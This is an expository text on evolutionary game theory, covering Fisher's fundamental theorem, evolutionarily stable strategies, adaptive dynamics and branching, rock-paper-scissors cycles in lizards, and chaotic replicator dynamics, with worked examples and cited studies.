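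Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that the theorem was correct and that its readers had misunderstood it. (This is the George Price who introduced the ESS with Maynard Smith.) When fitness can change over time, the change in mean fitness has two parts:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ dxᵢ/dt + Σ xᵢ dfᵢ/dt.

The first sum is the change in mean fitness if every type kept its current fitness while the shares changed. Under the replicator equation, it equals the variance in fitness, so it can't be negative. The second sum is the average change in the types' own fitness, and it can have either sign. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) gives the same decomposition for games with two strategies.

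Fisher's theorem is only about the direct effect of selection. He assigned everything else to a change of "environment", which for him included climate, competitors and parasites, but also the make-up of the population itself and interactions between genes. On Price's reading, selection always makes a species fitter "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier", but those conditions have changed by the time the fitter types have spread.

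The Hawk-Dove game shows both parts. When 10 per cent of the population are Hawks, Hawks do better than Doves, and their spread directly raises the mean payoff by about 0.13 per unit of time. But everyone then meets more Hawks, which lowers the mean by about 0.30 per unit of time. Overall, the mean payoff falls by about 0.17 per unit of time.

Fisher had a reason to focus on the direct effect alone. Fitness here means the population's growth rate, which must stay near zero in the long run, or the species would die out or grow without limit. Losses from crowding and from the improvement of competitors must therefore roughly offset the gains from selection. A loss that is equal for all animals cancels out of the replicator equation, so a change in a game's mean payoff may change the number of animals rather than their growth rate.

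Biologists still disagree about how much Fisher's fundamental theorem matters. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* describes a consensus among mathematical population geneticists that the theorem is true but that nobody has yet found its biological significance. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, thinks the theorem's incompleteness is a virtue, because it isolates the part of evolution that produces adaptation and shows that selection adapts individuals, not species. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, stress that the theorem does not prove that selection always produces adaptation.

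These views are compatible because Gardner's point is about the direction of selection, not where the population ends up. The theorem also can't identify a Nash equilibrium, because the variance in fitness is zero at every rest point, including all-Dove.

### When partners share equally

The change of environment never undoes the gain in games with a symmetric payoff matrix, where any two individuals who meet receive the same payoff. Suppose animals hunt in pairs, split the catch, and coordinate with one of two signals, A or B. Two A-signallers get 2 each, two B-signallers get 1 each, and a mismatched pair catches nothing.

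Let aᵢⱼ be the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, so that fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ. The environmental part of the change in mean fitness is then

Σᵢ xᵢ dfᵢ/dt = Σᵢⱼ xᵢaᵢⱼ dxⱼ/dt.

Because aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼ over i is fⱼ, and the whole expression becomes Σⱼ fⱼ dxⱼ/dt. This is exactly the direct effect of selection, which equals the variance. Therefore

df̄/dt = 2 Var(f).

A strategy that earns more than average also gives its partners more than average. As it spreads, the mean payoff rises because more individuals use the strategy, and rises by the same amount again because everyone has better partners.

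In such games the ESSs are exactly the strict local maxima of mean fitness. As before, π(x, x) is the mean payoff in population x, and p is an ESS exactly when π(p, x) > π(x, x) in every other state x near it. Now take the state y that lies in the same direction from p as x does but twice as far away, so that y = 2x − p. (If x is close enough to p, then y is also a possible population state.) Multiplying out gives

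π(y, y) = 4π(x, x) − 2π(x, p) − 2π(p, x) + π(p, p).

With equal sharing, π(x, p) = π(p, x), and so

π(p, p) − π(y, y) = 4[π(p, x) − π(x, x)].

The left side is positive for every nearby y if p is a strict local maximum of mean fitness. The right side is positive for every nearby x if p is an ESS. Since the two sides are equal, each property implies the other.

But a local maximum need not be the highest one. In the hunting game, if a share a of the population uses signal A, an A-signaller earns 2a and a B-signaller earns 1 − a. Signal A spreads only if more than a third of the population already uses it. If fewer do, the population moves to the local maximum where everyone uses B and the mean payoff is 1, although it would be 2 if everyone used A. Bratus and colleagues generalize this to any number of strategies that each work only with partners using the same one. The strategy with the largest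 product of payoff and starting share wins.

### When selection lowers the mean

Equal sharing is a strong assumption, and without it selection can reduce mean fitness throughout. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game about cooperation, a cooperator helps its partner and a defector doesn't. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If a fraction c of the population cooperates, a cooperator's fitness changes by 3c − 1 on average and a defector's by 3c.

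Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so the share of cooperators falls at the rate c(1 − c). Selection directly raises the mean payoff at the same rate. But each individual now meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the mean three times as fast. The mean payoff, 2c, therefore falls until nobody cooperates and everyone earns 0. All-defect is a strict Nash equilibrium, and thus an ESS, but it has the lowest mean payoff of any population state.

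Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, describes a less abrupt version in which animals in a group compete for shared resources. An animal that puts a share x of its effort into competing, in a group where the average is y, has fitness (x/y)(1 − y). The factor x/y is its success against its neighbours, and 1 − y is what the group has left to produce. When everyone competes equally hard, fitness is simply 1 − y, so everybody would do best if nobody competed much. Yet if neighbours are no more alike than strangers, selection favours ever more competition until the group produces nothing. (Similarity between neighbours, for instance among relatives, moderates the outcome.)

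In the Hawk-Dove game the loss is only partial. Some animal gets the resource in every meeting, so the average animal gains V/2. When a share p are Hawks, a fraction p² of meetings are fights between two Hawks, and each of these fights costs one of the two animals C. The mean payoff is therefore

V/2 − Cp²/2,

which with V = 4 and C = 16 is 2 − 8p². In an all-Dove population it is 2, and at the ESS, with a quarter of Hawks, it is 1.5. A population that starts with few Hawks loses mean fitness as it approaches the equilibrium, while one that starts with half Hawks gains, rising from 0 to 1.5. Whether selection improves the average thus depends on the side from which the population arrives.

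### Are all ESSs peaks of mean fitness?

Bratus and colleagues state a theorem that every evolutionarily stable equilibrium is a strict local maximum of the "fitness surface", their name for mean fitness as a function of the population state. The Hawk-Dove equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, but the mean payoff rises as the share of Hawks falls below 25 per cent, from 1.5 at the equilibrium to about 1.54 at 24 per cent. The equilibrium is therefore not a local maximum, and the theorem is false as stated.

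The error is a missing term in the proof. The difference in mean fitness between a nearby state x and the equilibrium p is the sum of three terms:

- π(x, p) − π(p, p), the effect of changing how individuals play while their opponents stay the same;
- π(p, x) − π(p, p), the effect of changing the opponents while individuals play as before;
- a term that depends on the square of the distance between x and p.

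At an ESS that uses every strategy, the effect of changing one's own play is zero and the squared term is negative. The proof shows this and concludes that p is a peak, but it leaves out the effect of changing the opponents' play. If the share of Hawks increases by ε, that effect is −4ε and the squared term is −8ε². For small changes, the opponents' effect is much larger than the squared term, and it is positive whenever Hawks become rarer.

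The theorem does hold if π(x, p) = π(p, x) for every strategy x, because the proof for equal sharing used only this condition. It means that the equilibrium strategy and its opponent earn the same on average, whatever the opponent plays. For an ESS that uses every strategy, the condition is also necessary. The Hawk-Dove game doesn't meet it, because a Hawk earns 1.5 against the equilibrium strategy, which loses 1.5 against the Hawk. Bratus and colleagues use an equivalent condition elsewhere in the book to determine when an equilibrium coincides with an extreme point of the surface, but they don't include it in this theorem.

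One of their own examples also contradicts the theorem. Three types form a ring in which each helps the next to replicate, at rates of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35. The population has a single stable equilibrium with all three types, which is an ESS. Mean fitness is about 0.098 there, but it peaks at about 0.101 at a different mixture.

Some games meet the restriction without equal sharing in each encounter. In rock-paper-scissors with 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, equal thirds is an ESS, and when any strategy plays against this mix, both earn 1/3 on average. The population's mean payoff is highest at equal thirds, but it can fall on the way there. If the population starts with half rock, half scissors and a trace of paper, rock takes over and the mean payoff falls from about 0.25 to nearly 0 before paper becomes common.

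In every game of this kind, an ESS is a local maximum of some function, though that function is not generally mean fitness. Milchtaich (2023) defines a "rooted potential", a function that depends on the strategy chosen as its root. An equilibrium strategy is an ESS exactly when it is a local maximum of the function rooted at that strategy. In games with an ordinary potential, a single function that tracks every player's incentives, the rooted potential coincides with it. In other games each root has its own function, so there may be no single function that increases as the population evolves from every starting point.

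### For the bearer or for the species

If a trait is a best response, we can say it is good "for the bearer", compared with the available alternatives and given the present population. For instance, a Dove retreats from a Hawk to avoid injury to itself. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also good for the bearer, even though a population of defectors is worse off than a population of cooperators.

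To be "for the species", a trait would at least have to raise mean fitness. Hawk behaviour doesn't, since the species would do best without it. Geneticists discovered that selection doesn't maximize mean fitness. Gardner argues that this refuted adaptation for the good of the species, though the geneticists thought it had refuted the idea that organisms are adapted to maximize their own fitness.

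In the hunting game, a shared signal benefits both the bearer and the population, so it is good for the species, but this doesn't explain why it evolved. Signal A spread because A-signallers caught more than B-signallers, and it would have spread for the same reason even if the population had been worse off. To claim that the signal evolved because it was good for the species, a biologist would need evidence of selection between populations, in which those with the better signal outlasted or replaced the others.

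## Do traits that vary by degrees evolve to an equilibrium?

In the games so far, each organism uses one of a few strategies, such as Hawk or Dove. But a bird's beak can be any size within a range, and most mutations change it only slightly. As with claws on a fitness landscape, each small step has to be an improvement at the time. Since the 1990s, biologists have studied such traits with methods called adaptive dynamics. These methods show that a series of small improvements can lead a population to an equilibrium, but also to a point where any slightly different animal would do better.

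### Invasion fitness and the selection gradient

Whether a rare mutant can spread depends on its invasion fitness, s(y, x), which is its long-term growth rate when it has trait value y and the rest of the population, the residents, has trait value x. The mutant disappears if its invasion fitness is negative and can spread if it is positive, although it may still die out by chance while it is rare. The residents' own growth rate, s(x, x), is zero because a population that has settled at its normal size neither grows nor shrinks in the long run.

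Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, assume that organisms reproduce asexually and that mutations have small effects. They also assume that mutations are rare, so that the population settles down again before the next one arrives. For a mutant close to the residents,

s(y, x) ≈ g(x)(y − x).

Here g(x) is the selection gradient, the slope of s(y, x) with respect to y at y = x. If g(x) is positive, only mutants with a larger trait value can invade. Such a mutant normally replaces the residents, since by the same approximation the resident type has a negative growth rate once it is rare. The trait therefore keeps changing in the direction of the gradient until it nears a singular point, a value x* at which the gradient is zero.

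For example, animals in the Hawk-Dove game might inherit a probability of attacking. A mutant with probability y earns (y − x)(2 − 8x) more than residents with probability x. The gradient is 2 − 8x, which is zero at x = 1/4, so the singular point is the ESS found earlier.

### Two tests for a singular point

Because the slope is zero at a singular point, the curvature ∂²s/∂y² determines whether nearby mutants can invade. If the curvature is negative, the residents are at a local fitness maximum, so every nearby mutant does worse and cannot invade. The point is then an ESS, at least against small mutations. If the curvature is positive, the residents are at a local fitness minimum and every nearby mutant can invade.

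Whether selection leads to the point depends on what happens in populations that are not yet there. The gradient must be positive below x* and negative above it, so it must fall as x increases through x*. Biologists call a singular point with this property convergence stable. The slope of the gradient at x* is

dg/dx = ∂²s/∂y² + ∂²s/∂x∂y.

The first term is the curvature again. The second measures how a change in the residents alters the advantage of having a larger trait value. If large residents make it less useful to be large, this term is negative, and it can outweigh a positive curvature. When it does, selection leads the population to a fitness minimum. If the second term is positive and large enough, selection leads the population away from a point that no nearby mutant could invade.

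On a fixed fitness landscape the second term is zero, so both tests give the same answer and a population that climbs a hill stays at the top. The difference also doesn't appear in the Hawk-Dove game, where the curvature is zero because a mutant's payoff is a linear function of its probability of attacking. In the usual model of the sex ratio, the payoff is likewise a linear function of the proportion of sons. Geritz and colleagues show that in games between two pure strategies an ESS is automatically convergence stable. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (2023), Maynard Smith and Price's original definition of an ESS already contained the idea of convergence. Convergence became a clearly separate condition only when biologists studied continuous traits with nonlinear fitness functions.

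There are four combinations:

| | Selection leads towards the point | Selection leads away from it |
|---|---|---|
| No nearby mutant can invade | the population arrives and stays | an ESS that the population does not reach |
| Nearby mutants can invade | the population arrives at a fitness minimum | the population moves away |

A game about shared work shows how an ESS can be unreachable. Suppose animals work in pairs, and an animal that makes an effort y with a partner that makes an effort x gains 3xy and loses y². When nobody else makes any effort, a mutant that makes an effort y gains nothing and loses y², so zero effort is a strict Nash equilibrium and therefore an ESS. But when all residents make an effort x, a mutant's advantage is (y − x)(2x − y), and the gradient is x, so any population that makes some effort evolves to make more.

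This is consistent with the theorem that a strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. That theorem applies to a population in which a few animals make an effort and nearly all the others make none. Animals that make an effort of 0.1 would have to exceed a third of the population before they did better than the idlers. Convergence stability, by contrast, concerns a population in which every animal has shifted slightly. If they all make an effort of 0.1, they earn 0.02 each, while a lone idler among them earns nothing.

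### Led to a fitness minimum

The standard example of a population that evolves to a fitness minimum is a model of competition for food. *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation* (Dieckmann and Doebeli, 1999) illustrates it with birds whose beak size determines the size of the seeds they eat. Let x be the difference between a bird's beak size and the size for which food is most plentiful. The carrying capacity K(x) is the number of birds with a given x that the habitat can support, and it follows a bell curve that peaks at x = 0, here with a standard deviation of 2. Birds with similar beaks compete for the same seeds, so the strength of competition C between two birds falls with the difference between their beak sizes, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

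Residents with beak size x settle at their carrying capacity. If a bird without competitors has a growth rate of 1, a rare mutant's invasion fitness is

s(y, x) = 1 − C(x − y)K(x)/K(y).

A very small change in beak size hardly reduces competition with the residents, because the competition curve is flat at its top. The gradient therefore depends only on the carrying capacity and equals K′(x)/K(x) = −x/4. Selection makes small beaks larger and large beaks smaller until the population's beak size reaches x = 0.

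At that point,

s(y, 0) = 1 − exp(−y²/2 + y²/8) = 1 − exp(−0.375y²).

This growth rate is zero for the residents and positive for every other beak size. A mutant at y = 1 grows at a rate of about 0.31. Its carrying capacity is 12 per cent lower than the residents', but each resident competes with it 39 per cent less strongly than with another resident. The curvature is 0.75 and the second term in the slope of the gradient is −1, so the slope is −0.25. The population evolved to the residents' beak size because this slope is negative.

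The peak of the carrying capacity is a fitness minimum whenever the competition curve is narrower than the carrying capacity curve. If the competition curve had a width of 3 instead of 1, the curvature of fitness at 0 would be about −0.14, and the population would evolve to 0 and stay there.

A population with a single beak size is largest when that size is 0, even though each bird then has the lowest fitness of any available type. Geritz and colleagues show that this can't happen if organisms affect one another through only one quantity, such as the abundance of a single food. An ESS is then always a type that maintains the highest population density or the lowest resource abundance, at least compared with similar types. In the beak model, birds deplete some seed sizes more than others, so a mutant can escape competition by eating different seeds.

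### What becomes of "it evolved to do X"

Suppose the birds start with small beaks, at x = −2. Each mutant that replaces the residents has a slightly larger beak, and it spreads because the seeds it can eat are more plentiful. The history claim "medium beaks evolved to eat the most plentiful seeds" is true of every step. The best-response claim is false while the trait is still improving, as one would expect, and it is still false once the population has reached medium beaks.

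The human taste for sugar became a poor response because the food supply changed. In the beak model, the supply of seeds stays the same, but medium beaks stop being a good response because so many other birds have them. A biologist who saw beaks change steadily and then stop at 0 might easily mistake this for an equilibrium. To check whether it is one, they would have to measure whether birds with slightly smaller or larger beaks leave more offspring than the typical bird.

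### How one population becomes two

An asexual population does not stay at this fitness minimum for long. Suppose it comes to contain two types, at −0.1 and 0.1. Each has a growth rate of about 0.02 when it is rare among the other, so neither can eliminate the other. For two such types x₁ and x₂ near a singular point, Geritz and colleagues show that a further mutant's invasion fitness is proportional to

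(y − x₁)(y − x₂) ∂²s/∂y².

With positive curvature, this is negative between the two types and positive outside them, so each successful mutant is more extreme than the type it came from. The mutant displaces that type, and the two types in the population grow further apart, a process called evolutionary branching. With negative curvature, only mutants between the two types could invade, and the population would eventually return to a single type.

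Branching requires mutations of finite size. Two types can coexist only in a zone around the singular point, and this zone shrinks as mutations get smaller. Equations that treat evolution as perfectly smooth therefore describe the approach to the point but not the split into two types.

In the beak model, the branches move apart until the advantage of competing less with each other balances the loss of carrying capacity. With widths of 2 and 1, they stop at about −0.99 and 0.99, where birds from different branches compete one-seventh as strongly as birds from the same branch. The habitat then supports about 55 per cent more birds than when all beaks were medium. But each branch is again at a fitness minimum (a mutant at 2, for instance, grows at about 0.22), so the branches can split again.

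This process wouldn't end at any fixed number of types, because a mutant with a sufficiently extreme beak always escapes nearly all competition. The model has a state where no beak size has an advantage, but it requires a continuous spread of sizes along a bell curve with a width of √3. Real populations are finite and can't fill the ends of such a curve. Dieckmann and Doebeli simulated individual asexual organisms with a peak carrying capacity of 500 and competition 0.4 times as wide as carrying capacity. The population split into two clusters.

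Other models come to a definite end. Geritz and colleagues considered a habitat with three equally large patches, each with a different best trait value. The three best values are evenly spaced, and survival in each patch falls along a bell curve around its own. The result depends on the ratio of the spacing to the width of these curves:

- Below 1.22, the population evolves to a generalist that no nearby mutant can invade.
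- Between 1.22 and 2.10, it first evolves to the same generalist and then splits into two types, which together are uninvadable.
- Above 2.10, one of the two types splits again, and the population ends with one specialist for each patch.

When the ratio exceeds 1.93, there is a combination of three types that no other type can invade. But between 1.93 and 2.10, a population that starts with one or two types never reaches this combination by small mutations, because it stops evolving at the two-type state.

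Sexual reproduction can prevent the split. Dieckmann and Doebeli found that a randomly mating population doesn't split for any combination of widths, because matings between different types keep producing intermediate offspring. The average beak then stays at 0 although birds with extreme beaks have higher fitness. When the researchers also allowed mating preferences to evolve, birds came to prefer mates with similar beaks, and in one run the population split after about 200 generations.

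### Evidence from bacteria and viruses

The best-studied laboratory case involves the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. When it grows on a mixture of glucose and acetate, it consumes the glucose first, releasing more acetate, and then switches to acetate when the glucose runs out. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* (Herron and Doebeli, 2013) examined three populations that each started out genetically uniform and grew in well-mixed flasks for 183 days, or about 1,230 generations, with a daily transfer to fresh medium. The researchers sequenced DNA from frozen samples taken at 16 times in each population.

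All three populations split into slow switchers, which grow faster on glucose, and fast switchers, which take less time to begin using acetate. By generation 342, mutations typical of slow switchers had spread to more than 65 per cent of the bacteria in every population. The first mutations typical of fast switchers became common only after that, presumably because slow switchers left more acetate unused. Of 45 mutations found in the sequenced bacteria, 21 affected a gene that had also mutated in the same type of switcher in another population.

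A rival explanation is clonal interference, in which several lineages acquire about equally useful mutations and none quickly replaces the others. Herron and Doebeli accept that it may explain some of the changes within each type. But earlier experiments on two of these populations had shown that each type has an advantage when rare, which clonal interference does not explain. Competition also seems to keep the types different. Tyerman, Bertrand and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement*, found that such types become more alike when competition between them is relaxed.

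The match with the theory is still loose. The bacteria diverged through a few mutations with large effects, and slow switchers remained much closer to the ancestor than fast switchers did. The sequences also can't show whether the population was at a fitness minimum before it split.

In *Competition-driven eco-evolutionary feedback reshapes bacteriophage lambda's fitness landscape and enables speciation*, Doud, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied a virus that can enter bacteria through either of two receptors and that evolves in the laboratory into two specialists. They built all 512 combinations of nine mutations that had appeared during this process and measured their fitness in five environments, which differed in the competing virus or the available hosts. They then simulated evolution 500 times under each of several models. A single type nearly always took over when fitness was fixed,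 but most runs ended with two coexisting types when fitness changed with the composition of the population. This is good evidence that competition caused the split, although the virus first evolved towards one specialization and did not have to pass through a fitness minimum midway between the two.

### How common is branching?

*Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (2010) calls branching a generic feature of adaptive dynamics because it appears in many models with frequency-dependent selection. Waxman and Gavrilets (2005) are more cautious in their review of adaptive dynamics, and regard its methods as useful approximations with limits. We can't tell from the number of models that branch how many populations meet the models' conditions.

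Recent experiments suggest that one of those conditions is common, at least in microbes. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) reports that most early beneficial mutations in a long-running *E. coli* experiment had fitness effects that depended on how common the mutations were, even though researchers had kept the environment simple. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* (2023), researchers took one of two coexisting types from that experiment and grew it alone. After about 60 generations, two of 12 cultures again contained a second type.

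Other results suggest the opposite. In *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations*, Buckling, Wills and Colegrave found that populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* became much less able to diversify as they adapted. Doud and colleagues contrast their virus with pupfish. Other researchers found that the peaks of the pupfish fitness landscape hardly depended on how common each competitor was. Okasha, who uses fitness minima to argue against the selected-effects theory, says it is unknown how often real populations fail to converge to a stable equilibrium.

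## What happens when the population never settles?

A population can keep changing forever even if no new mutants appear and the payoffs stay the same. The simplest example is Rock-Paper-Scissors, where each strategy beats one other and loses to the third. In *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014) find such cycles of dominance among predators and prey, microbes, and marine organisms that overgrow one another. They consider such cycles common wherever three or more strategies compete.

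### Spiralling in, circling and spiralling out

Suppose a win adds w to an individual's payoff, a loss subtracts l, and a tie adds nothing, where w and l are positive. If r, p and s are the shares of the population playing rock, paper and scissors, then rock earns ws − lp on average, paper earns wr − ls and scissors earns wp − lr. When the shares are equal, all three strategies earn (w − l)/3. Equal shares are therefore a Nash equilibrium for any w and l, and the game has no other.

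The product of the three shares shows which way the population moves. It is 1/27 at equal thirds, smaller in every other state, and zero when a strategy is missing. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the product changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the mean payoff, which works out as

d ln(rps)/dt = ½(w − l)[(r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)²].

The sum of the squares is positive everywhere except at equal thirds, so the direction depends only on whether w or l is larger.

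- If w exceeds l, the product rises and the population spirals in to equal thirds, which is an ESS.
- If w equals l, the product never changes and the population goes round a closed loop for ever. From a start with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, every strategy's share swings between 19 and 50 per cent.
- If l exceeds w, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals out towards the edge, where at least one strategy is missing.

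Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, use a weighted version of this product for games with any number of strategies. If the weighted product always rises or always falls, it shows whether the population settles, but in some larger games it does neither.

Any difference between w and l, however small, turns the closed loops into spirals. The loops also disappear if generations are separate, because the population then moves outwards, as in Taylor and Jonker's example.

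On an outward spiral, one strategy after another takes over nearly the whole population. While rock dominates, paper grows at the rate w and scissors shrinks at the rate l. Scissors then takes l/w times as long to recover as it took to shrink, so each period of dominance lasts l/w times as long as the one before. Suppose l is 2 and w is 1, and paper is down to 1 per cent when rock takes over. Scissors will be down to about 0.01 per cent when paper takes over, and rock will be down to about one in 100 million when scissors takes over. A real population would soon lose a strategy by chance. If it lost rock, scissors would eliminate paper, leaving a population of scissors alone, which is not a Nash equilibrium because a single rock-player would do better.

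### The side-blotched lizards

The best-known natural example comes from the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively, who followed male side-blotched lizards on a sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) opens with their 1996 paper. Orange-throated males fight readily and hold large territories, while blue-throated males are less aggressive and hold smaller ones. Males with yellow-striped throats look like receptive females, hold no territory and sneak matings.

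Sinervo and Lively estimated a male's fitness by counting the females whose home ranges overlapped with his alone and adding his share of those whose ranges overlapped with several males'. Orange males took females from blue neighbours, and yellow males gained from having orange neighbours. In 1992, for instance, a blue male had 0.11 fewer females to himself for each additional orange neighbour, while a yellow male gained 0.23. Blue males gained from yellow neighbours, which later work attributes to the way blue males guard their mates.

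The most common type was blue in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995, which is the order the game predicts. But one cycle isn't enough to tell whether the population was circling, spiralling in or spiralling out, and Sinervo and Lively had no clear evidence that any type was fitter than the others in 1992 or 1993.

*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used more than twenty years of counts from the same site, along with counts from three populations that researchers founded nearby in 1999, each with a different colour made most common. The study estimated payoffs from changes in the types' shares between years, which reflect survival as well as mating. Each type was again the best reply to one of the others, but each did worst against its own kind. In the notation above, even losing gives a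 higher payoff than a tie, so l is negative and the population should spiral in towards a stable mix. Under average conditions it would quickly approach 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow.

According to Friedman and colleagues, the frequencies of the lizard types keep cycling because summer heat and crowding change the payoffs every year. In many years the equilibrium moves so far that it contains only two types, and the population starts moving toward a new equilibrium before it has reached the old one. Shared weather would also explain why the cycles of the four populations, which started out of sync, synchronized within a decade.

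*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) has since undermined these models' assumption that the three types come from three versions of one gene. The study found only two versions of the relevant stretch of DNA. All 44 orange males tested had two copies of one version, while 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other. Most yellow males had the same genetic make-up as blue males. A male with this make-up apparently turns blue if he gets a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Fourteen years of field surveys support this explanation, because blue and yellow males became common in the same years, when orange males were rare.

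Some of the models that Corl and colleagues ran with two versions of the gene and this flexibility settled to a steady mix, and others cycled. One cycled every six generations, which is close to the roughly five-year cycle observed in nature, whereas the three-version model took 44 generations. In simulated populations of 100, the three-version model lost a version of the gene within 1,000 generations in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent for the two-version model when 40 per cent of the flexible males became yellow.

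The shares of the lizard types do rise and fall, partly because of frequency-dependent selection, but nobody has shown that they would keep doing so in a constant environment. Biologists also disagree about how many other species play such games. In *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006) analysed four mating systems, found a cycle of best replies in three of them and concluded on that basis that the game is common in nature. Corl and colleagues call examples rare. A cycle of best replies doesn't guarantee that the population itself cycles. In damselflies, one of the three cases, each type does worst when it is common, which tends to hold the population near a stable mix.

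### What the average over a cycle can rescue

Even when a population never reaches its equilibrium, it may average out to it. Suppose it follows a closed orbit that takes time T, with all strategies present. Under the replicator equation, ln xᵢ changes at the rate fᵢ − f̄. After time T it is back at its starting value, so

(1/T) ∫ (fᵢ − f̄) dt = 0.

All strategies therefore have the same average fitness over the orbit. When individuals meet at random in pairs, each strategy's fitness fᵢ is linear in the shares, so its average over the orbit equals its value at the average state. So all strategies have equal fitness at the average state, which makes that state a Nash equilibrium.

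The same argument works for an irregular path, as long as no share gets arbitrarily close to zero and the game has only one equilibrium with all strategies present. Then ln xᵢ stays within fixed limits, so its total change divided by the elapsed time tends to zero. The argument fails for the outward spiral, where the average keeps cycling with the population. With l = 2 and w = 1, each period of dominance is twice as long as the last, so the strategy whose period has just ended has dominated for about four-sevenths of the elapsed time.

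Where the result holds, a biologist can estimate the equilibrium from a long series of observations and use it to predict invasions. Because payoffs are linear, a rare mutant with a fixed strategy has the same long-run growth rate in the cycling population as at the equilibrium.

Even with this result, the best-response claim can be false of the animals alive at a particular time. If w = l = 1 and half the population plays rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, then paper earns 0.25, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so three-quarters of the population would do better by switching to paper. The history claim that paper evolved to beat rock is true at that moment and stays true later, when paper is doing badly, though whether paper has a function throughout is a separate question. The result also doesn't rule out invasion by a mutant that can adjust its behaviour, because an animal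 that always played the current best reply would earn more than the population mean at every point on the cycle.

### Chaos with four strategies

Three strategies can't produce chaos under the replicator equation. The population state is then a point in a triangle, and because two paths can never cross, they can't tangle in a flat space. With four strategies the state moves in three dimensions, where paths can pass over and under one another. Skyrms (1993), in *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium*, examined this game, in which a is a number to vary:

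| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | −1 | −1 | −10 | 1,000 |
| strategy 2 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1,000 |
| strategy 3 | a | 0.5 | 0 | −1,000 |
| strategy 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs of 1,000 are less extreme than they look, because strategy 4 makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the population at equilibrium. When a is 2.4, the population spirals into a mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium becomes unstable as a rises from 2.41 to 2.42, and at 2.55 the population settles into a cycle around it. The population returns to the same state after two loops when a is 3.885 and after four when a is 4, but when a is 5 it never returns to the same state.

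To test whether this last motion was chaotic, Skyrms computed Liapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby paths separate. The largest was 0.010 doublings per unit of time, so the difference between two almost identical populations doubles about every 100 units. A biologist with slightly inaccurate measurements could not predict the shares far ahead. The evidence is numerical, not a proof, but the result hardly changed across repeated runs, the longest covering a million units of time.

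Skyrms concludes that such explanations should center on the attractor rather than the equilibrium. When a is 5, the game still has an equilibrium, but it is unstable and the population never settles there. By the argument above, the equilibrium would give the population's long-run average if no share came arbitrarily close to zero. Even attractors have limited explanatory value if populations take very long to reach them. When a is 4, the population moves so irregularly at first that an observer could mistake the cycle for chaos.

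It remains unclear how common such behaviour is. The game is a version of a known model of three interacting species, so it isn't just a mathematical curiosity. But chaos is impossible in some classes of games. In *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026) studied four-strategy games that are equivalent to ones in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If all four strategies persist, every population that contains them all either stays constant or keeps repeating the same cycle. For games in general, mathematicians have identified 49 types of behaviour with three strategies, but Chen and colleagues report that nobody has completed the list for four or more.

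### Can a strategy survive if it is never the best?

When the mix of strategies in a population keeps changing, so does the best reply. But under the continuous replicator equation, a strategy that is not the best reply to any mix still disappears.

The simplest case is a strictly dominated strategy, which always earns less than some other strategy. Suppose strategy i always earns at least d less than strategy j. Then

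d ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)/dt = fᵢ − fⱼ ≤ −d.

The ratio of i to j falls exponentially, and since the share of j can't exceed one, the share of i falls to zero. The argument doesn't assume that the population settles, so it also applies to cycles and chaos, as long as j is present at the start.

Some strategies are never a best reply, even though no single alternative always beats them. For each one, some mixture of the other strategies earns more against every population. The continuous equation eliminates these strategies too, even if no individual plays the mixture, because each one's share shrinks relative to a weighted geometric mean of the shares of the strategies in the mixture.

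Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) showed in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* that this second result can fail when generations are separate. In their game, three strategies, A, B and C, play Rock-Paper-Scissors with 2.35 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A fourth strategy, D, earns 1.1 against each of them. An equal mixture of A, B and C earns about 1.117 against any of the three, the average of 2.35, 1 and 0. Against D, the mixture also earns more than D does, so D is never the best reply.

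Yet when all four strategies are present at the start, D survives unless A, B and C have exactly equal shares. When D is rare, the shares of the other three spiral outwards until one strategy, say A, makes up nearly the whole population. The mean payoff is then about 1, so D, with 1.1, grows by 10 per cent per generation. C does much better, with 2.35, but is so rare that it hardly raises the mean. D therefore spreads whenever the population is close to losing one of the other three.

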